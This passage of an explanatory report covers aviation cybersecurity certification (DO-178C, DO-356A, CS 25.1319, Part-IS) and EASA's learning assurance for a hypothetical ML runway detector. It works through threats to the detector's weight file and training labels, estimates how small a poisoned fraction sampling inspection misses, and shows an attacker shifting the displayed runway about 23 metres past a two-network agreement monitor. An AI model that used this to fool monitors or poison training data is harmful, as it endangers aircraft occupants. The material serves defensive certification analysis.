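Butcher also explains why even the strictest coverage measure is not enough. In one example, a set of tests achieves 100% MC/DC and finds no bugs. The testers then run the same tests without resetting the program in between, and its internal state builds up. Coverage is again 100%, but this time the program overflows a buffer, meaning that it writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. The loader would have such a flaw if each rejected file left a few bytes behind and the fiftieth rejection filled the buffer. An attacker could submit fifty bad files in a row, which no requirement would prompt a tester to do.

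HICLASS, the British aerospace research project for which Butcher wrote, noted that DO-356A gives no guidance on how much refutation is enough. Level C software has 62 objectives and a target of 100% statement coverage, but refutation has no comparable stopping point. Butcher advises applicants to combine several methods and state the limits of each in the plan. This makes the evidence easier to judge, but two applicants could still do very different amounts of testing for the same SAL.

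### A gateway with a low DAL and a high SAL

The two levels can differ widely. For example, a gateway computer between the mechanics' wireless network and the aircraft's control network might send fault records out and let software updates in. If it stops working, the mechanics carry the updates aboard on a laptop. If it accidentally damages an update, the receiving computer detects the wrong checksum and rejects the file. The worst failure condition is therefore minor, and the gateway gets DAL D.

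A flight guidance computer at DAL B sits behind the gateway. An attacker who gets through can send the computer a malicious update with a correct checksum, and the effect could be hazardous. The gateway's filter prevents this attack, so it needs SAL 3. Under DO-178C alone, the team would have to meet only 26 objectives and wouldn't have to show how thoroughly its tests exercised the filter's code.

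Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, saw a contradiction in pairing a high security level with a low DAL. They distinguished a measure's effectiveness, which is how well it protects when it works properly, from its conformity, which is how far one can trust it to work as intended. A filter with this pairing would have to be very effective, but nobody would have carefully checked that it worked. They suggested giving the highest DAL to the function with the highest security level.

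Their security levels came from the 2010 version of ED-202 and ran from E to A, depending on how much a measure reduced the likelihood of an attack. The mismatch could therefore also go the other way, since a measure that reduced the likelihood of a catastrophic attack by one step got DAL A but only security level D. DO-356A removes this mismatch by tying the SAL to severity, but the gateway problem remains because the DAL still does not account for attackers. The team can solve it by adding the SAL's development objectives to its level D process, or by putting the filter in its own partition and developing only that part more rigorously.

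### One life cycle or two?

Some practitioners want a single life cycle for safety and security. LDRA's *DO-326B/ED-202A Trusted Aerospace Cybersecurity Framework Guide* argues that upgrading already certified software for security is either costly or ineffective. If the loader's developers discovered after certification that they had forgotten to make it reject old versions, they would have to revise the requirements, design, code and tests, and measure coverage again. A joint process can also expose conflicts between safety and security early. For instance, locking the loader after three invalid signatures hinders an attacker, but it could also prevent mechanics from installing an urgent correction. Camacho thinks that teams used to safety work will find adding security fairly intuitive. LDRA sells tools for both kinds of work, and Camacho works for Parasoft, another tool company, so both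 have a commercial interest in combining them, but late changes are expensive regardless.

One reason to coordinate two life cycles is that security and software assurance differ in scope. Torens compares DO-326A with ARP4754, the standard for whole aircraft and systems, rather than with DO-178C, and concludes that security has to enter aircraft development at the highest level. For example, a software team that sees only the gateway can't know what an attacker could reach through it. The two processes also run on different schedules, since a threat rating can go out of date while the DO-178C evidence stays valid.

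In practice the two views are fairly close. LDRA notes that the security standards defer to DO-178C where the two run parallel, and Torens acknowledges that the security standards rely on ordinary development work. The points of exchange suggest that teams should share requirements, configuration records and problem reports but keep risk assessment and refutation separate. Blanquart and colleagues, who wanted a harmonised process, made a compatible proposal to base the rigour of implementation on the safety level and the strength of protection on a study of the threats.

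### Weights as parameter data

The loader is ordinary software, but the file it loads is harder to fit into DO-178C. The closest category is the parameter data item, a set of data that changes what a program does without changing its code. Configuration tables and databases are typical examples.

Much of this category suits a neural network. According to the FAA, developers must plan how the software will use the data, assign the data a software level, and control loading and compatibility. The high-level requirements describe the file's structure and the attributes of its elements. The configuration index lists the file, and the team must be able to regenerate the file from its archive. Retraining the network may give slightly different weights, so the detector's team would have to archive the trained model and regenerate only the converted file.

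DO-178C lets a team verify parameter data separately from the code only if, among other conditions, it can verify all behaviour of the code that results from the data. This condition is an obstacle for machine learning weights. It is realistic for a table of 200 runway widths, since a reviewer can compare each entry with published figures, but no reviewer can tell whether an individual weight is right by looking at it. Testing every input is also impossible, because there are about 10⁶³¹⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale images of 512 × 512 pixels with 256 shades.

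Dmitriev and colleagues therefore reject this category for neural networks. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, from which developers write the code. This works at level D, where DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, but it doesn't solve the problem at level C, the detector's level, where those objectives apply.

The difficulty is visible in the code itself. A typical layer of a network computes

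h = max(0, Wx + b)

where x is the layer's input, W and b contain its weights, and h is its output. A low-level requirement to multiply, add and replace negative results with zero traces neatly to a few lines of code. But the same lines would run a runway detector, a cat recogniser, or a network that always draws the runway too far to the left. Traceability shows that the arithmetic is right and leaves open what the network has learned.

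Structural coverage has the same weakness. Ordinary software branches, so different inputs execute different code, but a network processes every image through nearly the same sequence of operations. Dmitriev and colleagues cite the 2017 study *DeepXplore*, in which a single randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. The detector's team could therefore meet the level C coverage target with one photograph.

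### What the checks reveal about the detector's weight file

Suppose the file contains five million one-byte weights and has one of three problems: random damage, deliberate substitution after release, or weights from poisoned training data. In the second case, the attacker recomputes the checksum and leaves the format unchanged. The table shows which of these problems each check would reveal if the team ran it on the file on the aircraft.

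| Check | Random damage | Substituted weights | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header and file length | Only if the damage affects them | No | No |
| Range of each weight | No | No | No |
| Statement coverage of the code | No | No | No |
| Checksum inside the file | Almost certainly | No | No |
| Same outputs as the archived trained model | If the damage affects a tested image | If a tested image triggers the error | No |
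| Accuracy on test images | If the damage is serious enough | If enough images trigger the error | If enough images trigger the error |
| Fingerprint compared with the approved record | Yes | Yes | No |

The range check cannot detect altered weights because every possible byte is a valid weight. Whether the accuracy test detects them depends on the test images. If the attacker's error appears only below a certain height and few test images come from there, average accuracy hardly changes. Experiments with altered weights show how far an attacker can exploit this gap.

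Comparing fingerprints detects any substitution. The comparison relies on configuration management, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider applicable to any kind of data. But a matching fingerprint proves only that the aircraft has the approved file, and that file may have been produced from poisoned data. EASA's learning assurance is a response to this gap.

Refutation has a similar limit. A fuzzing tool can find a weight file that crashes the loader, because a crash is easy to detect. But when the same tool feeds strange images to the network, the network still returns four runway corners, and the tester needs to know the true position to recognise a wrong answer.

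### Two networks instead of one

A redundant design can get a similar system to level C. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images using two different neural networks in parallel. A monitor passes on the first network's output only if both networks report the same sign in roughly the same place. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that two dissimilar networks are unlikely to make the same mistake, so each can be level D while the whole system reaches level C.

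The team examined the 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. It met 14 directly and covered four that call for tests of the finished code by testing the network model instead. For the remaining five, which include objectives on traceability and test coverage, the team relied on the two-network design to compensate for the missing evidence.

Whether the result holds against an attacker depends on what the networks share. The team trained each network on images from a different flight simulator and kept the data in separate repositories, so an attacker who poisoned one set would affect only one network. Other requirements called for different programming languages, hardware and developers. But none of the eight architectural requirements covered how the weights are loaded onto the aircraft. If both weight files were signed with the same key and loaded through the same data loader, an attacker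 who obtained the key could replace both networks with versions that produce the same wrong output.

Replacing only the first network might be enough. The monitor divides the area where the two networks' boxes overlap by the total area that they cover, and it blocks the output if the result is below 0.32. The team chose this value to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. For two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the measure is

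(1 − s) / (1 + s)

It falls to 0.32 when s is about 0.52. If the runway detector used the same threshold on an approach to a runway 45 metres wide, and the second network's box was exactly right, an attacker could move the displayed runway about 23 metres to one side and the monitor would still accept it. The displayed centreline would then be at the edge of the real runway. A stricter threshold would allow a smaller shift, but the display would blank more often because of disagreements between the networks that no attack had caused.

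## How the security process became binding, 2020 to 2026

DO-326A is a standard, so it does not by itself oblige anyone to follow the process it describes. For more than a decade after the 787, the FAA and EASA imposed security requirements on large aeroplanes one design at a time. The FAA issued 68 special conditions on cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022, according to its proposal for a general rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). Europe adopted general rules in 2020, and since 2025 it has also regulated the security of the organisations that design, build, maintain and fly aircraft.

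### Europe's general rule

The European wording came from the FAA's rulemaking advisory committee, which took on the task of recommending aircraft security rules in December 2014. Its working group, which included EASA, delivered a unanimous report in August 2016. EASA published its own draft in February 2019 and received 287 comments from 32 commenters, most of them supportive, according to EASA's *CRD to NPA 2019-01*. It adopted the final text in June 2020 as Decision 2020/006/R. The rules took effect in January 2021, according to the US Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected Areas Recommendations Report*.

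EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2020/006/R* (2020) explains why the agency replaced special conditions with general rules. The agency had used special conditions only for large aeroplanes, but the same threats could affect helicopters, engines and individual items of equipment with similar connections. General rules would also make requirements consistent across projects.

EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25* added CS 25.1319, the security rule for large aeroplanes. The manufacturer must protect the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEI) that may harm safety, by showing that it has identified, assessed and "mitigated as necessary" the security risks. Where the protections need upkeep, the manufacturer must also give operators instructions for maintaining them.

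The applicant must consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems", because an attack can spread from one to another. For example, the failure of the gateway in the maintenance network was itself minor, but the gateway protected a flight guidance computer. The reference to safety excludes attacks that cause only financial loss or loss of privacy. EASA does not review the theft of a credit card number from a cabin payment terminal in certification, and leaves it to the airline and the manufacturer.

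EASA's *Part-IS Implementation Workshop 2025* (2025) listed the counterparts for other products:

| Product | Security provision |
|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes | CS 25.1319 and Appendix H25.6 |
| Small aeroplanes | Guidance on 23.2500(b) |
| Large helicopters | CS 29.1319 and Appendix A29.5 |
| Small helicopters | CS 27.1319 and Appendix A27.5 |
| Engines | CS-E 20(d), 25(c)(13) and 50(l) |
| Propellers | CS-P 40(c)(13) and 230(g) |
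| Auxiliary power units | CS-APU 30(c)(13) and 90(d) |
| Equipment approved separately from an aircraft | CS-ETSO Subpart A, 2.6 |

### Assess, mitigate, verify

CS 25.1319 has only two sentences stating the requirement and one about method, so applicants turn to AMC 20-42 for the detail. AMC 20-42 recognises DO-326A for the process, DO-356A for the methods and DO-355 for aircraft in service, along with their European equivalents. It cites the 2014 edition of DO-355, not the later DO-355A in Papageorgiou's list.

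**Risk assessment.** The applicant carries out a product information security risk assessment (PISRA), for which EASA accepts the risk assessment process in DO-326A.

To mitigate risk, the applicant adds protection until every remaining risk is acceptable. The work is complete when the product has no identifiable vulnerabilities, or when nobody can cause an unacceptable effect by exploiting those that remain. Airbus asked in 2007 when a risk counts as mitigated, and this rule is close to the answer it wanted because it allows a known weakness to remain.

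The applicant must use a combination of analysis, robustness testing, inspections and reviews to show that the protection works. Testing from an attacker's point of view is required only "when necessary". AMC 20-42 doesn't define when that is, so the applicant and the agency have to settle it through the security assurance level and the plan.

Which risks are acceptable also depends on the aircraft. In EASA's example, an attack with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the threat, but acceptable on a large helicopter. The runway detector's weight file could therefore need a signature check in an airliner but not in a helicopter.

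The applicant still has duties after certification. It must tell operators how to keep the protection effective, including how to manage keys. It must also assess threats that the original PISRA did not foresee. For the detector, one such threat could be a newly published method of misleading runway-detection networks. If a threat is unacceptable, the applicant must notify the operators and the authority.

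### The American proposal

The FAA proposed its own version on 21 August 2024. It would add section 25.1319 for transport aeroplanes, 33.28(n) for engine controls and 35.23(f) for propeller controls. Congress had told the agency in 2018 to consider such a change.

| | European CS 25.1319 | Proposed US 25.1319 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | IUEI that may harm the aeroplane's safety | The same |
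| Assessment | Show that the risks have been identified and assessed | Identify and assess the risks from "all" IUEI |
| Mitigation | "As necessary" | "As necessary for safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness" |
| Upkeep | Instructions to operators where the protections require them | All instructions necessary to maintain the protections |
| Equivalent rules for other products | Engines, propellers, auxiliary power units, helicopters and separately approved equipment; guidance for small aeroplanes | Engines and propellers |

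The FAA attributes the difference in wording to its own drafting format and considers the two rules harmonised. The words "functionality" and "all" probably change little, because the opening sentence limits the rule to attacks affecting safety. Read alone, "functionality" could reach further than safety, and "all" might seem to bring back the absolute language that Airbus opposed in 2007. The FAA's explanation of the rule matters more, because the agency expects applicants generally to show that the design "prevents malicious changes" to systems needed for safe operation, which is the old wording of the special conditions. EASA asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so its text gives a clearer route to approval when a manufacturer finds an attack that is very difficult to carry out but that the design doesn't fully prevent.

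The larger difference is scope. The FAA left out small aeroplanes and helicopters because it considers the existing general rules for their equipment sufficient. The 2016 working group had mainly recommended policy changes for these aircraft rather than new regulations. A company installing the runway detector in a helicopter would therefore face a dedicated security rule in Europe but not in the United States.

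The FAA estimated that each special condition takes about 170 hours of its staff's time and costs $13,498. At the past rate of 68 in ten years, abolishing them would save it roughly $92,000 a year. It had no figures for what manufacturers would save. Because the direct saving is so small, the main argument for the rule is consistency between projects and with Europe. Where US and European rules differ, a manufacturer that wants approval in both places generally has to meet both sets.

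The FAA's rule was still a proposal when its status was last confirmed. By 1 June 2026, the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). In July, GAO, the congressional audit office, still wrote of the rule "if finalized in its current state" in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026). Meanwhile, the FAA continued to issue special conditions. In addition to those for the Boeing 757, it issued a set in June for a Honeywell modification of the Dassault Falcon 900EX business jet, summarised in PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026).

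American applicants must still meet security requirements, but the FAA sets them one project at a time. Under a special condition, the applicant submits a risk assessment, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and tests on a complete prototype show whether the protections work. The FAA accepts the RTCA standards as a method of compliance. If the protections depend on the airline, the airline must run an aircraft network security programme covering access, threats and incidents. The FAA can also require changes to aircraft already in service. In February 2026, it ordered the owners of certain Bombardier aeroplanes to fit locking features to network interfaces, as reported in National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

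Nobody can yet measure how much these requirements have improved safety. GAO knew of no successful cyberattack on aircraft electronics. The FAA's safety monitoring had produced three reports of cyber-related problems, and officials attributed none of them to a deliberate attack. Good protection could explain that record, but so could a lack of attempts or a failure to notice them.

### Part-IS and the organisation behind the aircraft

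CS 25.1319 protects a product. It doesn't say how the manufacturer should protect its own offices and servers, and the PISRA deals with them largely through assumptions. Part-IS, short for "information security", covers the organisations. It consists of two European regulations with different dates, set out in Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, a law firm's summary:

| Regulation | Applies from | Main organisations |
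|---|---|---|
| (EU) 2022/1645 | 16 October 2025 | Design and production organisations, airports, apron management services |
| (EU) 2023/203 | 22 February 2026 | Airlines and other operators, maintenance and continuing airworthiness organisations, training organisations, air traffic services, the authorities themselves |

Each organisation must run an information security management system (ISMS), which is mostly a set of responsibilities and procedures rather than software. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Annex II (Part-IS.I.OR)* (2023) describes it as a systematic way to establish, operate, review and improve an organisation's security. Managers set objectives, assign responsibilities and provide resources, and internal auditors check the results. An organisation can build on ISO/IEC 27001, the general international standard, but it must add the link to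 aviation safety.

Under point IS.OR.205, the risk assessment starts with an inventory of the organisation's activities, facilities, resources and services, and of the "equipment, systems, data and information" that contribute to them. The organisation also identifies its interfaces with other organisations where one could expose the other to risk. For each risk that could affect aviation safety, it combines the potential for the attack with the severity of the consequences, much as in a PISRA, and decides whether to accept or treat the risk. If it shares a risk with another organisation, it must tell that organisation.

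Part-IS also requires organisations to give staff a way to report security events internally. Organisations must be able to detect, respond to and recover from incidents, and must report certain incidents and vulnerabilities to their authority. Authorities can demand corrective action, revoke an approval, or impose fines of up to 4% of annual income or turnover.

Part-IS covers suppliers in two ways. IS.OR.235 applies when an organisation contracts out part of its security management, for example by paying another firm to monitor its network for intrusions. For other suppliers, such as a company that labels photographs, the organisation has to include the interfaces in its risk assessment and manage the relationship through its ISMS. A labelling company is unlikely to hold an aviation approval, in which case Part-IS would not bind it directly and the detector's developer would have to impose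 access rules and incident reporting by contract.

### How the two kinds of security depend on each other

An airline that operates an aircraft certified under CS 25.1319 is still subject to Part-IS. EASA explains in *Relationship between Part-IS and certified products* that the aircraft is an important element in the airline's own Part-IS scope, and that the airline must add organisational procedures to those that came with the certificate.

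However, the airline needn't analyse the aircraft from scratch. It may treat everything inside the certified perimeter as covered, provided the certificate is valid and it follows the manufacturer's instructions. The manufacturer relies on the airline to make its assumptions true, including its assumption about who can log in to the server that holds the detector's weight files, which Part-IS makes the airline's responsibility.

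Part-IS can also supply some of the certification evidence that DO-178C leaves out. EASA's certification experts told the workshop that an organisation's vulnerability and incident management may each cover a security assurance objective in DO-356A/ED-203A. This could help the detector's developer show that the signature check will remain effective in service.

The FAA's 2024 proposal regulates products and the instructions that come with them, and contains no single counterpart to Part-IS. A separate US proposal for drone service providers comes closer. According to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*, it would require providers to limit employees' access, prepare for attacks and measure whether their security policy works, and following ISO 27001 would be one way to comply.

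### Why machine learning needs organisational security

An attacker who targets the offices of an ordinary avionics software developer would usually have to alter code or a tool. A machine learning developer has more to protect. The runway detector's maker, for example, might be an approved design organisation that buys labelled photographs and trains the network on its own servers.

| Asset | Where it is | Covered by CS 25.1319? | Covered by Part-IS? |
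|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the detector's memory | Aircraft | Yes | The airline maintains the protection |
| Signed weight file before loading | Airline server or laptop | Through assumptions and instructions | Yes, at the airline or maintenance company |
| Signing key and store of trained models | Developer | Through assumptions | Yes |
| Training servers | Developer | Through assumptions at most | Yes |
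| Photographs and labels after delivery | Developer | Through assumptions at most | Yes, as data |
| Labelling accounts | Supplier | Through assumptions at most | Through the developer's interface and contract |

Only the item in the top row is carried on the aircraft. An intruder who changes anything in the lower rows before the developer signs the file can get a harmful network onto every aircraft that loads it, without touching any of them.

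Training data clearly fall under the "data and information" that contribute to an organisation's activities in IS.OR.205, quoted above, although the text does not name them specifically. EASA's guidance on machine learning makes the connection explicit in a provision called ORG-02. Organisations cannot rely on the certified perimeter to cover training data, because the data lie outside it. If the PISRA rests on the assumption that the labels are genuine and nobody at the developer checks them, no one has assessed the risk that they are not.

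The developer's assessment of the labelling interface might go as follows. The threat is that someone takes over a labeller's account and moves the runway corners in selected photographs. The consequence is a false runway position, which is major. The developer could respond by inspecting deliveries. If a fraction p of the labels is false and it carefully relabels n randomly chosen photographs, the chance of finding at least one false label is about

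1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the intruder has altered 500 of the 100,000 photographs in a delivery, relabelling 600 gives the developer a 95% chance of finding at least one altered photograph. If the intruder altered only 50, the chance falls to 26%, and the developer could take a single odd label for an honest mistake. The developer would have to relabel about 6,000 photographs to get back to 95%.

Inspection is a weak defence against a patient attacker, so the developer also needs to log every label change and control who can make one. A digital fingerprint of each delivery would reveal changes made afterwards on the developer's servers, but not those made at the supplier.

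The developer needs the log again if the intrusion is discovered after the network is in service. It has to find out which photographs the intruder changed and which versions of the network were trained on them, and it can't do this if it kept the final network but not the history of its data. If the altered labels could make the aircraft unsafe, the developer must report this to the authority under the product rules as well, and airlines will need to know which weight files to remove.

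### Early experience and the burden on small firms

Most of the published experience comes from the June 2025 workshop, held before either regulation applied. It describes how organisations prepared but does not show whether they became more secure.

Companies that already had management systems started from them. Secondo Mona, an Italian maker of fuel systems with about 340 employees, had held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate since 2022. It added security hazards to its safety records and used the same reporting form for both. The main security problems it detected in 2024 were phishing, misuse of its domain name and pretexting, in which someone uses an invented story to obtain information. At the airline Lufthansa Cargo, the process starts with operations staff, who identify a hazard, list the assets involved and pass the security requirements to their liaison with the security team.

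Ryanair's director of cybersecurity, Tom Stewart, described more difficulty. He said that the complexity of the rules often confused airlines' compliance teams, older technology was hard to protect, and departments worked separately. He also asked when a cyber risk becomes a safety risk. Part-IS depends on that boundary, and an airline with hundreds of computer systems has to draw it for each one.

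Small firms complained that the rules were disproportionate. Dan Banja of the European Council of General Aviation Support welcomed the exemption for flying schools with aircraft under 2,000 kilograms and for organisations that maintain light aircraft. But he said that the rules apply just above that weight, even though nothing really changes operationally. Such firms can apply for a derogation, which exempts them from some requirements, but applying takes considerable work and they must then keep documenting why they still qualify.

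EASA says every organisation in scope needs an ISMS, but not an equally elaborate one. Its oversight guidelines, presented on the second day of the *Part-IS Implementation Workshop 2025*, distinguish simple from complex organisations by their effect on the safety of others, their internal structure, and the complexity of their computer systems and data. The guidelines set no fixed threshold. Mario Lenitz of the Austrian authority, Austro Control, argued that older aviation criteria, such as a threshold of 20 employees, do not work for information security.

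Under the guidelines, an organisation should have suitable procedures, responsible staff and an initial risk assessment by the date Part-IS applies. It must then put the system into operation, and the authority confirms full compliance only after auditing the results. According to Jones Day, organisations have 18 months from 22 February 2026, which would be August 2027. Many are therefore still in transition in December 2026. The authorities also face problems, including a shortage of specialists and slightly different readings of the same requirements.

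This approach partly answers the complaint, because it lets a small workshop with standard office software write short procedures. The workshop still bears the cost of applying for a derogation or of finding someone who understands both security and aviation safety. The approach also does little for a small machine learning company. A firm of 15 people that trains the runway detector would count as complex on two of EASA's three criteria. Its structure is simple, but it runs specialised training systems, exchanges large amounts of data with suppliers, and produces a file that could affect a whole fleet.

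## EASA's learning assurance and information security objectives, 2021 to 2024

A manufacturer that follows DO-178C can show that the runway detector's code does the right arithmetic, but not that the network has learned to find runways. EASA proposes learning assurance as a way to show that it has, and has added three security objectives, IS-01 to IS-03, to address attacks on machine learning. Both appear in concept papers, in which the agency, before writing formal rules, tells applicants what it will probably expect of them.

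### From a joint study to Issue 02

Learning assurance came from a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. EASA consulted the public on a draft concept paper from April to June 2021. According to the draft, as quoted in Aviation Today (2021), assurance had to shift towards the data and the learning process because the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample would perform adequately on new data. For example, a detector trained mostly on dry runways may do badly on a wet one even if its code has no errors.

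The final version, EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, or Issue 01, came out in December 2021. It covers Level 1 systems, such as the runway detector, which help a person who makes and carries out the decisions. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* added Level 2 systems, which can choose and carry out actions under a person's oversight. The agency issued it as a consultation draft in February 2023 and as the finished Issue 02 in early March 2024. AIN's *EASA Provides More Guidance on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2024) appeared the same month. Issue 02 appears to be the latest finished version, since EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "Proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference.

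Meeting the objectives does not guarantee approval. EASA describes Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but the agency can apply it to a project through a certification review item, a document that sets out how the applicant will handle a specific issue. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that EASA was already applying its first two concept papers through special conditions, which the FAA also used for the 787.

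### The W-shaped process

EASA defines learning assurance much like development assurance, but for errors in a learning process. The resulting AI/ML constituent must meet its requirements, generalise well enough to new data, and be sufficiently robust. In 2021 the agency referred to guarantees that a network would generalise. Issue 02 refers instead to an adequate level of confidence, and adds that the model must be robust in all foreseeable conditions.

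EASA adds a second V to the V-model used in ordinary development, forming a W. Developers work down from requirements through data management to training, then up to verifying the trained model. They then work down to implementation and up to verifying the inference model. Traditional methods such as those in ARP4754B still apply to the requirements at the top. Developers can repeat any part of the process. For example, they may collect more photographs after a poor test result.

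The developers first write requirements for the AI/ML constituent, including security requirements (objective DA-02). If the PISRA calls for a limit on how far a marking beside the runway may shift the displayed position, the developers include that limit here. They also define the ODD as a set of parameters with ranges (DA-03) and set requirements for the data (DA-04), such as how accurately labellers must mark the runway corners. Under DA-08, they pass derived requirements back to the system processes, including the safety assessment. EASA does not mention the security assessment here, so the applicant should plan to inform the security analysts too, as with DO-178C.

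**Data management.** The developers collect, label and clean the photographs and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions during development, and the test set to verify the result. They must also check that the data cover the ODD. One method that EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into cells and count the data points in each. Suppose the detector's ODD has 10 ranges of distance, 5 of approach angle, 5 of sideways offset, 6 of brightness and 4 of visibility. This gives

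10 × 5 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 6,000 cells

With 100,000 photographs, each cell would contain about 17 on average. But most approaches follow the normal path in reasonable weather, so many cells could be empty. EASA notes that judging completeness requires several methods and a lot of expert work.

Before training, the developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm, and the acceptable levels of performance, stability and robustness (LM-02). They must confirm that the system cannot continue to learn in operation, because EASA does not yet accept systems that do. This also prevents an attacker from retraining the detector in flight by showing it misleading scenes.

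To verify the trained model, the developers measure its performance on the test set (LM-09), test it against its requirements (LM-10), and check that small fluctuations such as camera noise do not change its output too much (LM-12). They then test it in adverse conditions (LM-13). EASA suggests that the performance evaluation cover all pairs of ODD parameters. For the detector, this could mean 349 pairs of ranges, far fewer than the 6,000 cells. If poisoned training data caused an error only at short distance, with a left offset and in poor light, a test set could cover every pair and still miss the error. EASA also wants the test data to cover the whole ODD, but the applicant decides how finely to divide it.

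In the implementation step, engineers convert the trained model by removing parts needed only for training and turning the weights into constants. Any change that affects the model's behaviour has to go back through the learning process. The rest of the step is ordinary software or hardware development. EASA expects DO-178C or its hardware counterpart to be sufficient for this in many cases, but considers that graphics processors and similar chips will need further guidance.

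To verify the inference model, the developers check that conversion has preserved the model's properties (IMP-06), repeat the performance test (IMP-08), and test the constituent on the target hardware with its sensors (IMP-11). Finally, they confirm that the earlier checks were complete, a step EASA calls "verification of verification".

### Performance bounds and chosen images

Under LM-04, the developers must state how much worse the model might perform in operation than in development. One of the formulas that EASA gives for this difference, the generalisation gap G, is

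G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training images and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The quantity d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. With 100,000 images, a d of only 1,000 and a δ of 1%, the bound is about 0.23. If the detector failed on 2% of its training images, the developers could promise only that it would fail on fewer than 25% in operation. To reduce the gap to one percentage point, they would need about 124 million images. Large networks usually have a much higher d, and EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

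Developers can instead use the test set to derive a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. With 20,000 independent test images and the same δ, a standard statistical inequality bounds the gap at about 1.1 percentage points. But the applicant then needs a large test set in addition to the training set.

However, neither bound holds against an attacker, because both assume that the images in flight come from the same distribution as those in the data sets. Someone who places a marking beside a runway may deliberately create one of the rare images on which the network fails. A detector with an excellent bound could therefore still be easy to mislead.

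### Learning assurance objectives that help security

Several learning assurance objectives can also help against attackers, although most of them target accidental errors.

| Objective | What the developers do | Use against an attacker | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-04 and DM-07 | Set and check requirements for the origin, integrity and labelling of data | Reveals changes in storage or transit, and perhaps false labels | Changes made before the stage that the applicant treats as the origin |
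| LM-11 | Study how changes in the training data affect the trained model | Indicates how much harm a few false labels could do | Changes designed for maximum harm, if the study uses random ones |
| LM-13 | Test the trained model in adverse conditions | Includes adversarial inputs | Attacks that the testers did not try |
| IMP-06 and IMP-08 | Compare the inference model with the trained model | May reveal an alteration during conversion | Anything already wrong in the trained model |
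| CM-01 | Control versions of the data sets and tools as well as the model | Helps trace altered photographs to the networks trained on them | Alterations made before the first controlled version |

EASA's treatment of outside data leaves a gap for the runway detector. When data come from a supplier, EASA allows the applicant to treat a later stage, such as delivery, as the data's origin. The applicant should then explain how the supplier and others managed the data up to that stage, but this explanation is weaker evidence than a log of every label change.

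EASA also wants the test set to be independent, by which it means that the set shares no data points with the training and validation sets. Sets that meet this condition can still come from the same supplier, and an intruder who moved the runway corner labels in both the training and test sets could make a harmful network look accurate. Having a separate company label the test photographs would better protect the detector's developers.

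Another gap concerns models trained by someone else, which developers can adapt to their own task to save time and data. Under objective RU-01, they must compare the old and new tasks, ODDs and performance needs, and check the documentation, licence and development level. EASA does not list tampering among these considerations. If the detector's developers started from a downloaded network, they would have to deal with its origin under IS-01.

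### Adversarial tests under LM-13

LM-13 requires the applicant to verify and document the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions. EASA suggests testing difficult cases within the ODD, such as snow or fog, and inputs outside the range of the data. It also suggests adversarial test cases, which do not come from the requirements but could affect the model's behaviour. Testers therefore have to look for ways to make the network fail, as they do in refutation.

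They can automate part of this search with an optimisation program that starts from a photograph and looks for a small change that moves the displayed runway as far as possible. The developers can then add the altered images to the training data and retrain the network, but the testers will need new images because the old ones no longer provide independent evidence of robustness. EASA warns more generally that changing the model in response to a test result may make the test set invalid.

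EASA considers formal methods promising, but notes that they currently work only locally. A greyscale photograph of 512 × 512 pixels has about 10¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰ versions in which each pixel differs from the original by at most one shade. A formal proof could cover all of them, but testing could not. However, the proof would apply only to that photograph, and the camera will never record exactly the same image in flight.

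Objective IMP-10 also requires robustness tests for the inference model, but EASA's suggested method mentions only difficult cases and inputs outside the expected range. An applicant who followed both suggestions literally would test attacks on the trained model but not on the version installed on the aircraft. Storing weights with fewer digits changes the outputs slightly, so an attack that fails on one version may succeed on the other. The detector's testers should therefore run adversarial tests on both.

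### The security objectives

Issue 02 builds on the existing airworthiness security process in AMC 20-42. Applicants still follow its sequence of assessing, mitigating and verifying, and each of the three new objectives corresponds to one of these steps.

IS-01 requires the applicant to identify the information security risks that affect safety, for each AI-based system "and its data sets", and to address the threats specific to machine learning. The mention of data sets matters because CS 25.1319 covers training data only through assumptions, if at all. In its anticipated means of compliance (MOC), EASA suggests considering evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. It warns applicants not to regard an oracle attack merely as a loss of intellectual property.

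EASA describes evasion as a search for small perturbations that cause large changes in output. This description is narrower than its own example of a projector on the runway, because a projected image can be large and obvious. Developers who looked only for changes too small to see would miss that attack. But EASA offers its list of threats as a suggestion, and expects the relevant threats to vary between applications and over time.

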